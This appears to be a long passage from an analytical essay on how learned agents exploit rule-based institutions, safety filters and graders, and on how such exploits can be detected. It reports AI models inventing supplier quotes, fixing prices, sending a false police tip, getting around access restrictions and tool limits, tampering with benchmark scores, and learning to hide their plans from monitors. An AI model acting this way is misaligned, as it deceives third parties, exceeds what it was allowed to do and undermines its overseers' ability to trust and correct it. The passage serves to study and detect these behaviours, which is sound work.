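The model lost points for the exploit, so the reward in this test cannot explain it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour came from empathy with the customers. When one of them had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Several versions of the model saved during training looked for loopholes without being told to. Training a model to be helpful may therefore be enough to make it look for gaps in a policy, even if nobody rewards it for finding one.

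Anthropic then reworded the policy to state that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped. This is close to a component swap test. It also suggests that the model was taking a path it believed the policy left open. GPT-6 Astra similarly stopped using a chess engine once its instructions defined "your own ability".

The effect on the benchmark is harder to measure. After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. But the corrections also covered other errors in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only some of the difference.

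### What institutions have that schedulers lack

At a real airline, a supervisor who noticed the upgrade trick could forbid it the same day, or allow it only for a bereaved customer. The benchmark had no supervisor, and a scheduler doesn't have one either. Discretion makes an institution less predictable, but it also lets officials respond to a trick that no written rule covers.

Courts can also interpret a rule by its purpose. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2011, a trader had pushed a share price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that second. The price soon settled at €80.15, which gave the trader a gain of nearly 10%. European law banned trades that "secure" a price at an artificial level, and one could argue that holding a price for one second does not secure it. The court refused to require any minimum duration because that would have endangered the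 purpose of the ban, so an agent that found this gap in the wording could not have used it to escape the ban.

Penalties change the calculation further. Suppose an exploit earns €10,000 if it goes unnoticed, and costs a fine of €50,000 and earns nothing if the authorities catch it. With q as the chance that they do, the exploit pays on average only when

10,000 × (1 − q) > 50,000 × q

which means that q must be below 1/6, or about 17%. The StarCraft agents, by contrast, risked nothing worse than losing a simulated battle.

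But a penalty discourages a learned agent only if it lowers the agent's reward. If the fine arrives two years later and the agent discounts its rewards by 10% a month, the fine counts as about €4,000, and the exploit pays unless the chance of detection exceeds 71%. If training ends before the fine arrives, the fine has no effect on what the agent learns. The company that runs the agent still has to pay, so its managers have a reason to step in, but the agent has not learned to avoid the conduct.

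Slow feedback also makes exploits harder to learn. An agent can play a simulated game millions of times, whereas a taxpayer files one return a year and may wait several more years for an audit. An agent would have to work out a tax loophole from the text of the tax law or practise somewhere else first, because it would not discover one by filing random returns.

### What makes some institutions easy targets

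When an institution replaces its clerks with software, it loses their discretion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test by the security firm Aikido, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in a fictional gym's booking system in nine runs out of ten. The standard defence against such flaws is for the server to check whether the person making a request may view, change or delete the record. A receptionist can make the same check by asking whose booking it is. The test covered only one application, and the model ran without extended reasoning. Aikido's researchers think it would have refused more often with extended reasoning.

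Laws also have to be public so that people can obey them. Anyone can download a tax code, along with the guidance and court decisions that explain how officials apply it. Agents that reason from text can therefore start work on it straight away.

Agents that get few real trials can practise in simulation instead. A programmer can copy a tax formula exactly and let an agent file a million imaginary returns, as the workers in *The AI Economist* in effect did over their simulated years. It is much harder to simulate a suspicious tax inspector or an appeal court. Simulated practice should therefore make agents good at exploiting whatever an institution has automated, but teach them little about which schemes a judge would allow. If so, the pressure will reach booking systems, benefit calculators and electronic markets well before it reaches constitutions.

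### Breaking a rule instead of exploiting it

Much of the behavior people cite as evidence for Schneier's argument involves no loophole. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers and bargains with them by email, sets prices, and is scored on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with $4,967, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $3,839.

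Its successor Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, bargained more ruthlessly. It got a 40% price cut from a supplier and quoted competing offers that appeared nowhere in the simulation, such as 50 to 80 cents for a bag of chips. In a version where models compete, it persuaded all three rivals to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When its rival GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at markups of 22% to 75%.

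Outside the simulation, the price agreement would break competition law in most countries. It exploits no legal loophole, and nothing suggests that the model misunderstood what it was doing. The invented quotes were deception, while charging a desperate competitor more is hard bargaining that usually breaks no rule. None of this exploited a rule-based component. The simulation supports the premise about rewards, since a model scored only on money did things that a law-abiding shopkeeper would not. But the simulation has no competition authority, so it cannot show how the model would behave if cartels led to fines.

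The next set of cases happened on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that its models took during tests and everyday work inside the company. They differ in how the models treated the rules:

| What Claude did | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Exploited the software, and broke the usual rule against unauthorised access |
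| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Probably misunderstood what the task allowed |
| Reached data that required a fee or an access token | Broke an access restriction |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool | Exploited the tool's limits |

Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude reused access tokens, codes that prove a user has permission. Anthropic withheld most details to protect the organisations involved, so the classifications in the table are tentative.

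The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

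The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model probably failed to understand that it should not use a live police form for an exercise, rather than exploiting a loophole in the instructions, since it gained nothing beyond finishing the exercise. Either way, it broke a rule that applies to people, because giving the police false information is an offence in many places. The police's procedures worked as they should, and the model did not exploit them. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

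However, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Here slow feedback worked against the institution, which did not know for nearly twelve weeks that an agent had acted.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. It describes the real-world impact as minimal, and it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it improved its monitoring. These cases suggest a more ordinary route into institutions than the one Schneier describes. An agent can treat a fee, a login page or a form as one more obstacle to its task without having studied the law.

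### Two traders and a predictable robot

Courts have already had to decide whether people may legally exploit a fixed program. Norway's supreme court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) ruled on two day traders who had independently noticed the same weakness in a trading robot. The robot belonged to the broker Timber Hill and was a market maker, meaning it continually offered both to buy and to sell a share and earned the difference between the two prices. Whenever someone bought from it, it raised both prices, however few shares they bought.

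The traders, whom Finextra names as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money in three stages. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade.

1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner. The robot now buys at 100 and sells at 101.
2. The trader buys 10 shares at a time, at 101, 102, 103 and 104 kroner. The robot's buying price rises to 104.
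3. The trader sells everything back: 500 shares at 104 kroner, 500 at 103 and the last 40 at 102.

The shares cost 104,100 kroner and sell for 107,580, so the trader makes 3,480 kroner in a few minutes. The method also works in reverse, starting with a sale. It worked only with shares that few other people were trading, because their orders could disturb the pattern. Learning it took very little practice. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

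Prosecutors charged the two men with 72 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, which earned them about 399,000 kroner before fees. The Oslo exchange's monitoring system had raised automatic alarms several times, and on March 14, 2008, the head of surveillance briefly stopped trading in one of the shares. A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010. An appeal court acquitted them, and the supreme court upheld the acquittal three to two in May 2012.

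All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of market manipulation, since they gave misleading signals and created an artificial price. The majority acquitted because Norwegian law makes an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the words of an offence but legislators did not mean to punish. They reasoned that the men had traded openly, that experts said the market accepted such tactics, and that the trades did little harm to anyone but Timber Hill and led it to correct an inefficient program. They also thought that a firm might sensibly accept some losses to clever opponents as a cost of automation. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, reached this result with some doubt.

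The dissenting judges thought it mattered that the victim was a program. Judge Tønder argued that a human trader who kept losing money would soon notice and stop, whereas the robot's mistake continued for months and produced false prices each time. Tønder added that the traders should have reported the weakness to the regulator. The dissent explains well how a rule-based component differs from an ordinary opponent and seems to have the stronger argument on that point, though the majority was more convincing about the small amount of harm.

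The traders exploited the robot and broke the law if it is read by its wording alone, but the court would not punish them. Reading rules for their purpose had worked against the trader who held a price for one second, and this time it helped the defendants. Such reading therefore does not always protect an institution against clever conduct. It mainly makes the outcome harder to predict for everyone, including agents.

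A company whose learned agent did the same thing could not count on a similar acquittal. Lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove, so they based the ban on a trade's effects. An agent's trades could therefore fall under the ban even if nobody at the company had planned them. The argument that the defendants were small traders who did little harm would also hardly help a company whose agent traded hundreds of stocks at once.

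### What the Bank of England expects

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that if firms let advanced models trade with more autonomy, the models might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that set off or amplify price movements. They might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. They could also collude or manipulate the market without their managers intending or knowing it. The Bank presented these as possible scenarios and noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet seem to be widely used.

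It repeated this assessment a year later, with more urgency. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor wrote to a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly (Breeden, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In July 2026 the Bank called AI a growing threat to financial stability, mainly because of investors' heavy bets on AI companies and banks' exposure to cyberattacks (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*).

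The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents. The simulations are meant to show when agents start to behave alike and so worsen a crisis, and whether giving them objectives that reflect public policy would help. Such herding can happen without any agent exploiting another. The 2025 warning about models that deliberately cause stress describes a different behavior, closer to how the German electricity agent created demand for its own generators.

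## What happens when the fixed component is a safety filter?

Control engineers often put a fixed program, called a safety filter, between a learned agent and the machine it operates. The agent proposes an action, such as a burst of thrust, and the filter replaces the action if it would lead to an accident. The filter's effect on learning is easier to study than that of most components, because researchers can switch the filter off and watch what the agent does.

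### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² at most. At a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it can avoid a wall only if it is at least that far away. The safe set is all the combinations of distance and speed that satisfy this condition. A car moving at 10 m/s 2 metres from the wall is outside the safe set even though it has not hit anything yet, because it needs 10 metres to stop.

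Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define an ideal filter. Write s for the current state, a for the proposed action and φ(s, a) for the action the filter lets the machine carry out. In every state of the largest possible safe set, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) always keeps the system in the safe set.
- φ(s, a) = a if a already does so.

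Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the filter checks it once a second. If the agent proposes to coast, the filter allows it, because after a second the car would be 10 metres from the wall, which is exactly its stopping distance. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter substitutes a safe action, such as coasting, because after a second the car would be 9 metres away at 12 m/s and would need 14.4 metres to stop.

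A shield is a filter computed, before training, from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other corrects the agent's choice afterwards. In the paper's example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

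Filtering a controller's actions while it operates is also called run-time assurance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes filters that hand control to a simple backup controller from filters that change the proposed action as little as possible.

### Why an agent may never learn to brake

Suppose the car's agent earns reward for getting close to the wall quickly. One agent accelerates and then brakes at the last safe moment. Another always proposes full throttle, and the filter does the braking. The car moves the same way in both cases, so both policies are best responses to the filter and training doesn't favor the first. The second is also simpler to learn, but without the filter it drives the car into the wall.

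Alshiekh and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent which gets the normal reward after a correction never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on after training. This dependence is closer to overfitting than to an exploit, because a car that relies on the filter to brake still stops in time as long as the filter is there.

Hamilton and colleagues measured how often agents become dependent. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method, and tested them with the filter on and off. In one task, the agent steers a spacecraft towards another from 100 to 150 metres away and has to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. Agents trained with PPO and one type of backup-controller filter gave these results:

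| Training | Docked with filter on | Docked with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |

The fall from 92% to 34% happened because the filter had kept its agents from having the bad experiences that taught the agents in the second row to slow down. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty did no better on their own, so the fall is not evidence that the filter made its agents reckless.

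Agents did not always become dependent on the filter. Those that learned to balance a pendulum did equally well with and without it, and so did penalised agents in a three-dimensional version of the docking task. Even among agents trained in the same way, only some became dependent.

An agent can also depend on its filter without this showing in its success rate. In the two-dimensional task with a different filter, unpenalised agents docked in 85% of attempts with the filter on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they broke the speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps.

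*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more extreme case with simulated robots that share a space. Agents trained with a standard algorithm behind a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes when they ran without the filter. The paper identifies two causes. When the filter corrected an unsafe action, the algorithm credited the good result to the action the agent had proposed. The filter also kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the agents had no practice escaping them.

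In principle, an algorithm can avoid the first problem by learning from the action the machine carried out, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. But this does not suit PPO, which has to learn from its own proposals. When Hamilton and colleagues replaced those proposals with the filter's corrections in the training data, the agents almost never docked.

Some agents learn on their own to need the filter less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent learned to steer a drifting car, and the filter's corrections became smaller as training went on. At first, the car strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early, even with large corrections. Relying on the filter therefore probably reduced this agent's reward, whereas it doesn't in the wall example.

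### Charging the agent for each intervention

The obvious remedy is to make corrections expensive. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that this form worked best for a small drone:

reward = task reward − α × (size of the correction)²

where α sets how much corrections matter. If the car has to brake at 5 m/s² and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the correction is 7 and the agent pays 49α. If it proposes to brake at 4 m/s², it pays only α, and if it brakes fully it pays nothing.

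The penalty can nearly eliminate interventions. In the docking task with the second filter, it reduced them from about 242 in 349 steps to about one in 710 steps, but the trip took twice as long. A perfect learner could fly at the speed limit without triggering the filter, but a real one probably learns to stay well below it, because it tries slightly different actions at random during training and some of these would push it over the limit.

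Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that an agent trained with the penalty no longer maximises the true reward and is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions. The penalty may also be too small. Hamilton and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 for each step with an intervention, but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. This may explain why the penalised agents in the table's last row learned less caution than those in the second row. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), one form of penalty moves unsafe proposals only to the edge of the safe set, where a small error can make them unsafe again.

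Another approach is to withdraw the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the filter with a probability that falls over time, so the agent increasingly experiences the consequences of its own choices. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), an agent with a constant filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles. When the researchers phased the filter out, the agent learned both. Phasing out the filter makes sense in a simulator, but on a real robot it allows the accidents the filter was there to prevent.

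Gadipudi and colleagues avoid these accidents by training the agent to copy the filter's outputs in invented near-collisions. One practical reason to remove the filter is that, for 20 robots, it needs every robot's position and takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.6 for each robot's own policy. Robots trained with the new method that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. Under the same conditions, robots trained with an earlier method, *CBF-RL* (2025), which combines a filter with an extra reward for not needing it, collided in up to 44% of episodes. With the new method, robots that could see the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

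### Keeping the filter on

If the filter stays on, the agent's dependence on it does no harm. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. A perfect filter never changes a safe policy, so every safe policy remains available to the agent. Whatever the agent proposes, the machine carries out something safe. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy.

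The proof assumes that the agent starts in the safe set and that neither the filter nor the environment changes. Oh and colleagues also tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One checked each proposal by simulating what would happen next, and it prevented every violation. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and let some violations through. With either filter, the agents eventually earned at least as much reward as agents trained without one.

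Adding a safety filter only after training works less well than training with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots that had the same filter in training and in play won 76.5% of their simulated matches. When the researchers gave the filter to robots trained without it, safety rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. These robots kept proposing actions that the filter overrode.

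The robots trained with the filter were also harder to exploit. Their strongest opponent's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other robots. These figures come from a fixed pool of opponents, so an opponent trained specifically to beat the robots with the filter might do better, perhaps by learning when the filter makes them brake.

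### When the filter is wrong about the edge

An agent that earns more near danger will go as close as the filter allows, so an error in the filter's boundary matters a great deal. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vehicle on a line. Positions from −1 to 1 are safe, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, and the vehicle cannot accelerate or brake by more than 1 unit. With the paper's own filter, the agent moved along the edge of the safe set but always stayed inside the set.

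They also trained agents with a simplified filter that ignores the limit on braking. In effect, it caps the vehicle's speed at a fixed multiple of its distance from the edge:

| Filter during training and testing | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
| Simplified, speed up to 0.5 times the distance | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, speed up to 3 times the distance | −187.5 | 0% |

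With a multiple of 3, a vehicle 0.5 units from the edge is allowed to travel at 1.5 units per second, but it then needs 1.125 units to stop. With a multiple of 0.5, it is allowed to travel at only 0.25 units per second and stops within about 0.03 units.

The agent behind the more permissive filter earned more reward than any safe policy could, and this gain disappeared when the exact filter replaced the faulty one. This is an exploit, because a filter that never prevents a violation has failed completely at its job. The agent may have needed to learn very little, since constantly pushing outwards could be enough. Zhang and colleagues did not report how an untrained agent would have done with the same filter.

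### Filters on language models

Language-model agents also work behind filters. Some filters are fixed rules, such as a list of commands that an agent may run, and others are models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. A trained filter is not strictly rule-based, but an agent can adapt to it while its developers leave it unchanged, as the simulated wrestlers adapted to their frozen opponents.

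A model trained with a safety filter will probably come to depend on it too. If the filter replaces a harmful answer during training and the model still gets the reward, training won't teach the model to give a better one. The model may then be unsafe wherever the filter is missing, for example when a company publishes the model and people run it on their own computers. Developers could check for this as Hamilton and colleagues did, by training models with and without the filter and testing each both ways.

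Penalties should also carry over to safety filters, with the same weakness as in the vehicle experiment. A model that loses reward for each blocked answer learns to avoid being blocked, which differs from avoiding harm wherever the filter misjudges an answer.

The guarantees do not carry over to a safety filter, because no formula determines which sentences are harmful, whereas a car's safe set can be calculated from its speed, its brakes and its distance from the wall. The same account of how a poison works could help a doctor or a murderer, and a filter usually has no information about who will read it or what they will do next. Nobody can therefore prove that such a filter is perfect, which Oh and colleagues' theorem requires it to be. It will sometimes block harmless answers, which makes the model less useful, and sometimes let harmful ones through.

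Small corrections are also harder to make to text than to driving. A car can brake slightly more, but a harmful answer with a few words changed may be just as harmful or make no sense, so filters often block the whole answer. Oh and colleagues mention a related concern that safety training can weaken a model's reasoning. Their theorem does not show whether this is true, because safety training changes the model itself, while a filter changes only what gets through.

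Unlike a docking controller, a language model may also understand that something has blocked it and look for another way to finish its task, as Claude did on real websites. Those cases do not show that Claude learned to do this from training beside a filter. But OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for.

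## How could exploitation be detected?

Researchers found most of the exploits described so far by watching an agent or reading its code. This takes too long when thousands of agents are running, and it fails when a model has learned to hide what its monitors look for. More systematic methods exist, but each also flags behaviour that is not an exploit.

### Replacing the component

In a component swap test, the agent's return may fall simply because the new component is harder to work with. The tester therefore also needs a reference policy, which should be about as capable as the agent but must not have trained with the old component. The result is

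swap difference = (A_old − A_new) − (R_old − R_new)

where A is the agent's return and R is the reference policy's return, each with the old or the new component.

In the scheduler example, leaving early returns 90 under the old rule and 54.45 under the corrected one, while a reference job that always uses its full slice returns 55 under both:

(90 − 54.45) − (55 − 55) = 35.55

The earlier calculation for the same exploit gave 35 because the agent could choose the best policy under each rule. Here the agent keeps leaving early after the trick has stopped working, so it loses another 0.55.

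Real returns vary from run to run, and the formula combines four average returns. If each average has an independent standard error of 2, the swap difference has a standard error of 4, so a difference of 5 would be weak evidence of exploitation.

Overfitting also raises the swap difference. Suppose another agent uses its full slice but has learned to start work only when it sees a particular status message. The corrected scheduler words this message differently, so the job often sits idle and the agent's return falls from 55 to 20. The swap difference is 35, almost the same as for the exploit, even though this agent wasn't exploiting the scheduler.

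Retraining can help distinguish overfitting from exploitation. The overfitted agent can learn the new message and earn 55 again, but further training would not get the exploiting agent back to 90 under the corrected rule. The Pong agents look overfitted by this standard, since agents trained against the changed opponent from the start played well. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and legitimate tactics such as kiting can also stop working permanently.

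The tester therefore also has to measure harm to others or to the component's purpose. In the scheduler example, the exploiting agent reduces the rival job's processor time by 80%, while the overfitted agent doesn't reduce it at all. This measure is similar to the harm score for congestion controllers but uses a different baseline. To measure harm to the scheduler's purpose, an engineer could count how often it gives high priority to jobs that are not interactive.

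### New traffic for self-driving cars

Researchers working on self-driving cars have tried a swap on a larger scale. The benchmark nuPlan tests planners, the programs that decide where a car drives, in simulated traffic. The surrounding cars normally follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule that sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the car in front and their difference in speed. These cars keep to the centre of their lane, and at a junction they may drive straight into the tested car's path.

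Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced them with cars controlled by a learned model that gives way and changes lanes more like human drivers. They then scored the same planners in both kinds of traffic. On a set of difficult scenarios, the scores included these:

| Planner | Type | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | hand-written, with learned adjustments | 76.07 | 67.44 | −8.63 |
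| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 75.19 | 67.33 | −7.86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | hand-written | 62.26 | 57.49 | −4.77 |
| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 68.83 | 75.70 | +6.87 |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.34 | 73.41 | +13.07 |
| Replay of the recorded human drive | none | 68.80 | 85.85 | +17.05 |

PDM-Hybrid was the best planner in the old traffic of rule-based cars, and Diffusion-Planner was the best in the new traffic. Peng and colleagues suggest that the hand-written planners had benefited from the rule-based cars' simple behaviour. This is plausible for PDM-Closed, which uses the Intelligent Driver Model to plan and so may be unusually good at predicting cars that follow the same model.

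But the swap does not prove that any planner had learned an exploit. PDM-Closed and the Intelligent Driver Model were never trained, so they could not have learned one. PlanTF learned by imitating recorded drives, so it had no chance to learn how the rule-based cars would react to its driving. It probably did better in the new traffic because that traffic was more like the recordings. The effect also depended on the scenarios, and PDM-Closed lost only about one point on a more typical set.

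The swap difference also depends heavily on the choice of reference. For PDM-Closed, it is 3.09 with the Intelligent Driver Model as the reference, 20.93 with PlanTF and 24.91 with the recorded human drive. A tester who chose the reference after seeing the scores could make the same planner look almost free of exploitation or highly suspect, so it is better to choose the reference beforehand.

### Watching for odd behaviour

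If no second component exists for a swap test, a monitor can look for unusual behaviour instead. In 2022, researchers proposed anomaly detection, which compares an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy and raises an alarm if they differ too much. They had found that more capable agents often earned more of the measured reward but less of the true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped abruptly as agents became more capable, so a monitor that works on weaker agents may fail on stronger ones.

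Unusual behaviour is not necessarily bad, and a detector that looks for it would probably have flagged AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. It helps to know what an exploit of a particular rule would look like. For example, a text editor runs for about a millisecond and pauses at irregular moments, whereas the job exploiting the 10 ms limit pauses after 9 ms every time. Economists look for similar bunching in tax data, where many people may report incomes just below a threshold.

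An evaluator stress test checks for exploits of a grader by changing details that should not affect the quality of an answer, such as its formatting. If removing the bold type from an essay lowers its score from 8 to 5, the grader was probably rewarding the bold type. The tester has to be sure that the change did not make the answer worse, because even a fair grader would then lower the score.

Some scores are impossible to achieve honestly. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, language models wrote programs to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1, and the score was the sum of the circles' radii. The best valid score was about 2.636, but the stronger of two models also produced programs with scores above 10 billion when nothing checked for exploits.

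A short calculation rules such scores out. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area, which is 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal, which gives

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

The researchers discarded scores above 3, which no valid arrangement could reach.

Score ceilings exist for software speed too. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shortest possible running time for programs on a graphics processor from the number of operations, the amount of data and the chip's maximum speeds. A program scores 0.5 if it matches a baseline and 1.0 if it reaches the hardware's limit. For example, a program that must move 80 megabytes on a chip that can move 8 terabytes per second needs at least 10 microseconds, so a measured time of 2 microseconds must be wrong.

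However, a ceiling catches only exploits whose scores exceed it. A program that takes 20 microseconds but tampers with the timer to show 12 would stay within the limit. Lin and colleagues used runtime checks and code analysis instead of the ceiling to flag 14.5% of their agent's submissions as reward hacking. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a program that saved its first result and returned it on every later run. It passed the correctness checks and seemed far faster than it was. An improbable score below the ceiling is still a good reason to read the program, as the unusually cheap CloudCast planners showed.

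### Why rare exploits produce false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If a share p of all runs contains an exploit, the detector's precision, meaning the share of its alarms that are correct, is

precision = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to 10,000 runs at the two exploit rates METR measured for o3, roughly 30% and 0.7%, and at two others:

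| Runs with an exploit | Exploits caught | Honest runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 0.7% | 56 | about 497 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 2% |

If 70 of 10,000 runs (0.7%) contain exploits, a detector that catches 56 of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs leaves somebody with about 550 runs to check. Its precision is about 10%. Catching all 70 exploits would raise that only to 12%, but reducing false alarms to 0.5% of honest runs would raise it to 53%, even with 56 caught. Researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the runs contain exploits, so precision in those tests can be much higher than in ordinary use.

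### Having another model read the code

In Vesper, the system that produced the circle programs, a second agent reads each new program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the grader. Vesper excludes flagged programs so that it doesn't base later ones on them. The second agent, which used the inexpensive model GPT-5.1-codex-mini, flagged 7.8% of the programs written by the more capable GPT-5.2-codex in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none of the programs written by GPT-5.1-codex-mini itself.

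The Vesper researchers conclude that more capable models exploit graders more often. They did not report how accurate the second agent was, and a model might overlook its own tricks, so the zero tells us little. But the scores also support their conclusion. Without the second agent, GPT-5.2-codex produced impossible scores, while GPT-5.1-codex-mini never got above 2.636. Each setting had only two runs, and the inspection did not clearly improve the search. GPT-5.2-codex's best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without it, so discarding impossible scores was enough in this task.

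A detector's accuracy is easier to measure on runs that people have already labelled. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests detectors on 517 conversations between users and coding agents, 268 of which contain an exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score penalises both missed exploits and false alarms.

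Opus 4.5 was the most cautious detector. When it judged conversations one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits. The models recognised altered tests fairly well but struggled with exploits that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They often excused an exploit because the user had accepted the work or the agent had openly described what it did. They did better when most of the conversations in a group were honest, which is encouraging because exploits are usually rare.

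A record of an agent's actions may not be enough to tell whether it exploited the system. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model was given the task, the agent's actions and the final result, and had to decide whether the agent had exploited the evaluation. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The record showed what the agent had tried, but the model would also have needed the grader's code to determine whether the attempt could work, and the grader's log to determine whether it did. Similarly, a job that pauses after 9 ms looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the scheduler's rule.

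*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) had much more success detecting exploits in programming problems. Language-model judges were highly effective when it was clear whether an agent had cheated. The researchers also ran each program on tests the agent had not seen, which a program with memorised answers should fail, but this improved detection very little. The exploits in *EvilGenie*, such as edited test files, may have been easier to recognise than those in *BenchShield*.

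### Reading a model's reasoning and activations

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have used this reasoning to detect exploits. A written plan to fool a grader is still strong evidence of exploitation, but the absence of one is becoming weaker evidence that the model is behaving as intended. Models can now solve more problems without writing down the steps, and they are getting better at controlling what they write. Training against a monitor can also teach them to hide their plans.

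Some detectors instead use a model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it writes. *HackTrace* (2026) found that such a detector should be trained on whether an agent attempted an exploit, not whether it succeeded. Researchers also have to make sure that the detector isn't just recognizing problems that tend to attract cheating. The detector needs no second language model, and it can raise an alarm before the agent has finished its turn.

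Detection gets harder if developers also use the detector in training, because the agent then gains by fooling it. *HackTrace* reports that a model penalised for triggering a word-based detector learned to avoid detection. An activation-based detector kept working, and training with it led to the least cheating.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, prepared their detector for this by training it against a model that tried to fool it. The rewards came from a second, fixed model that scored each answer. The detector used that model's activations to estimate the probability A that an answer was genuine, and the researchers then trained new models with

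adjusted reward = reward × A^γ

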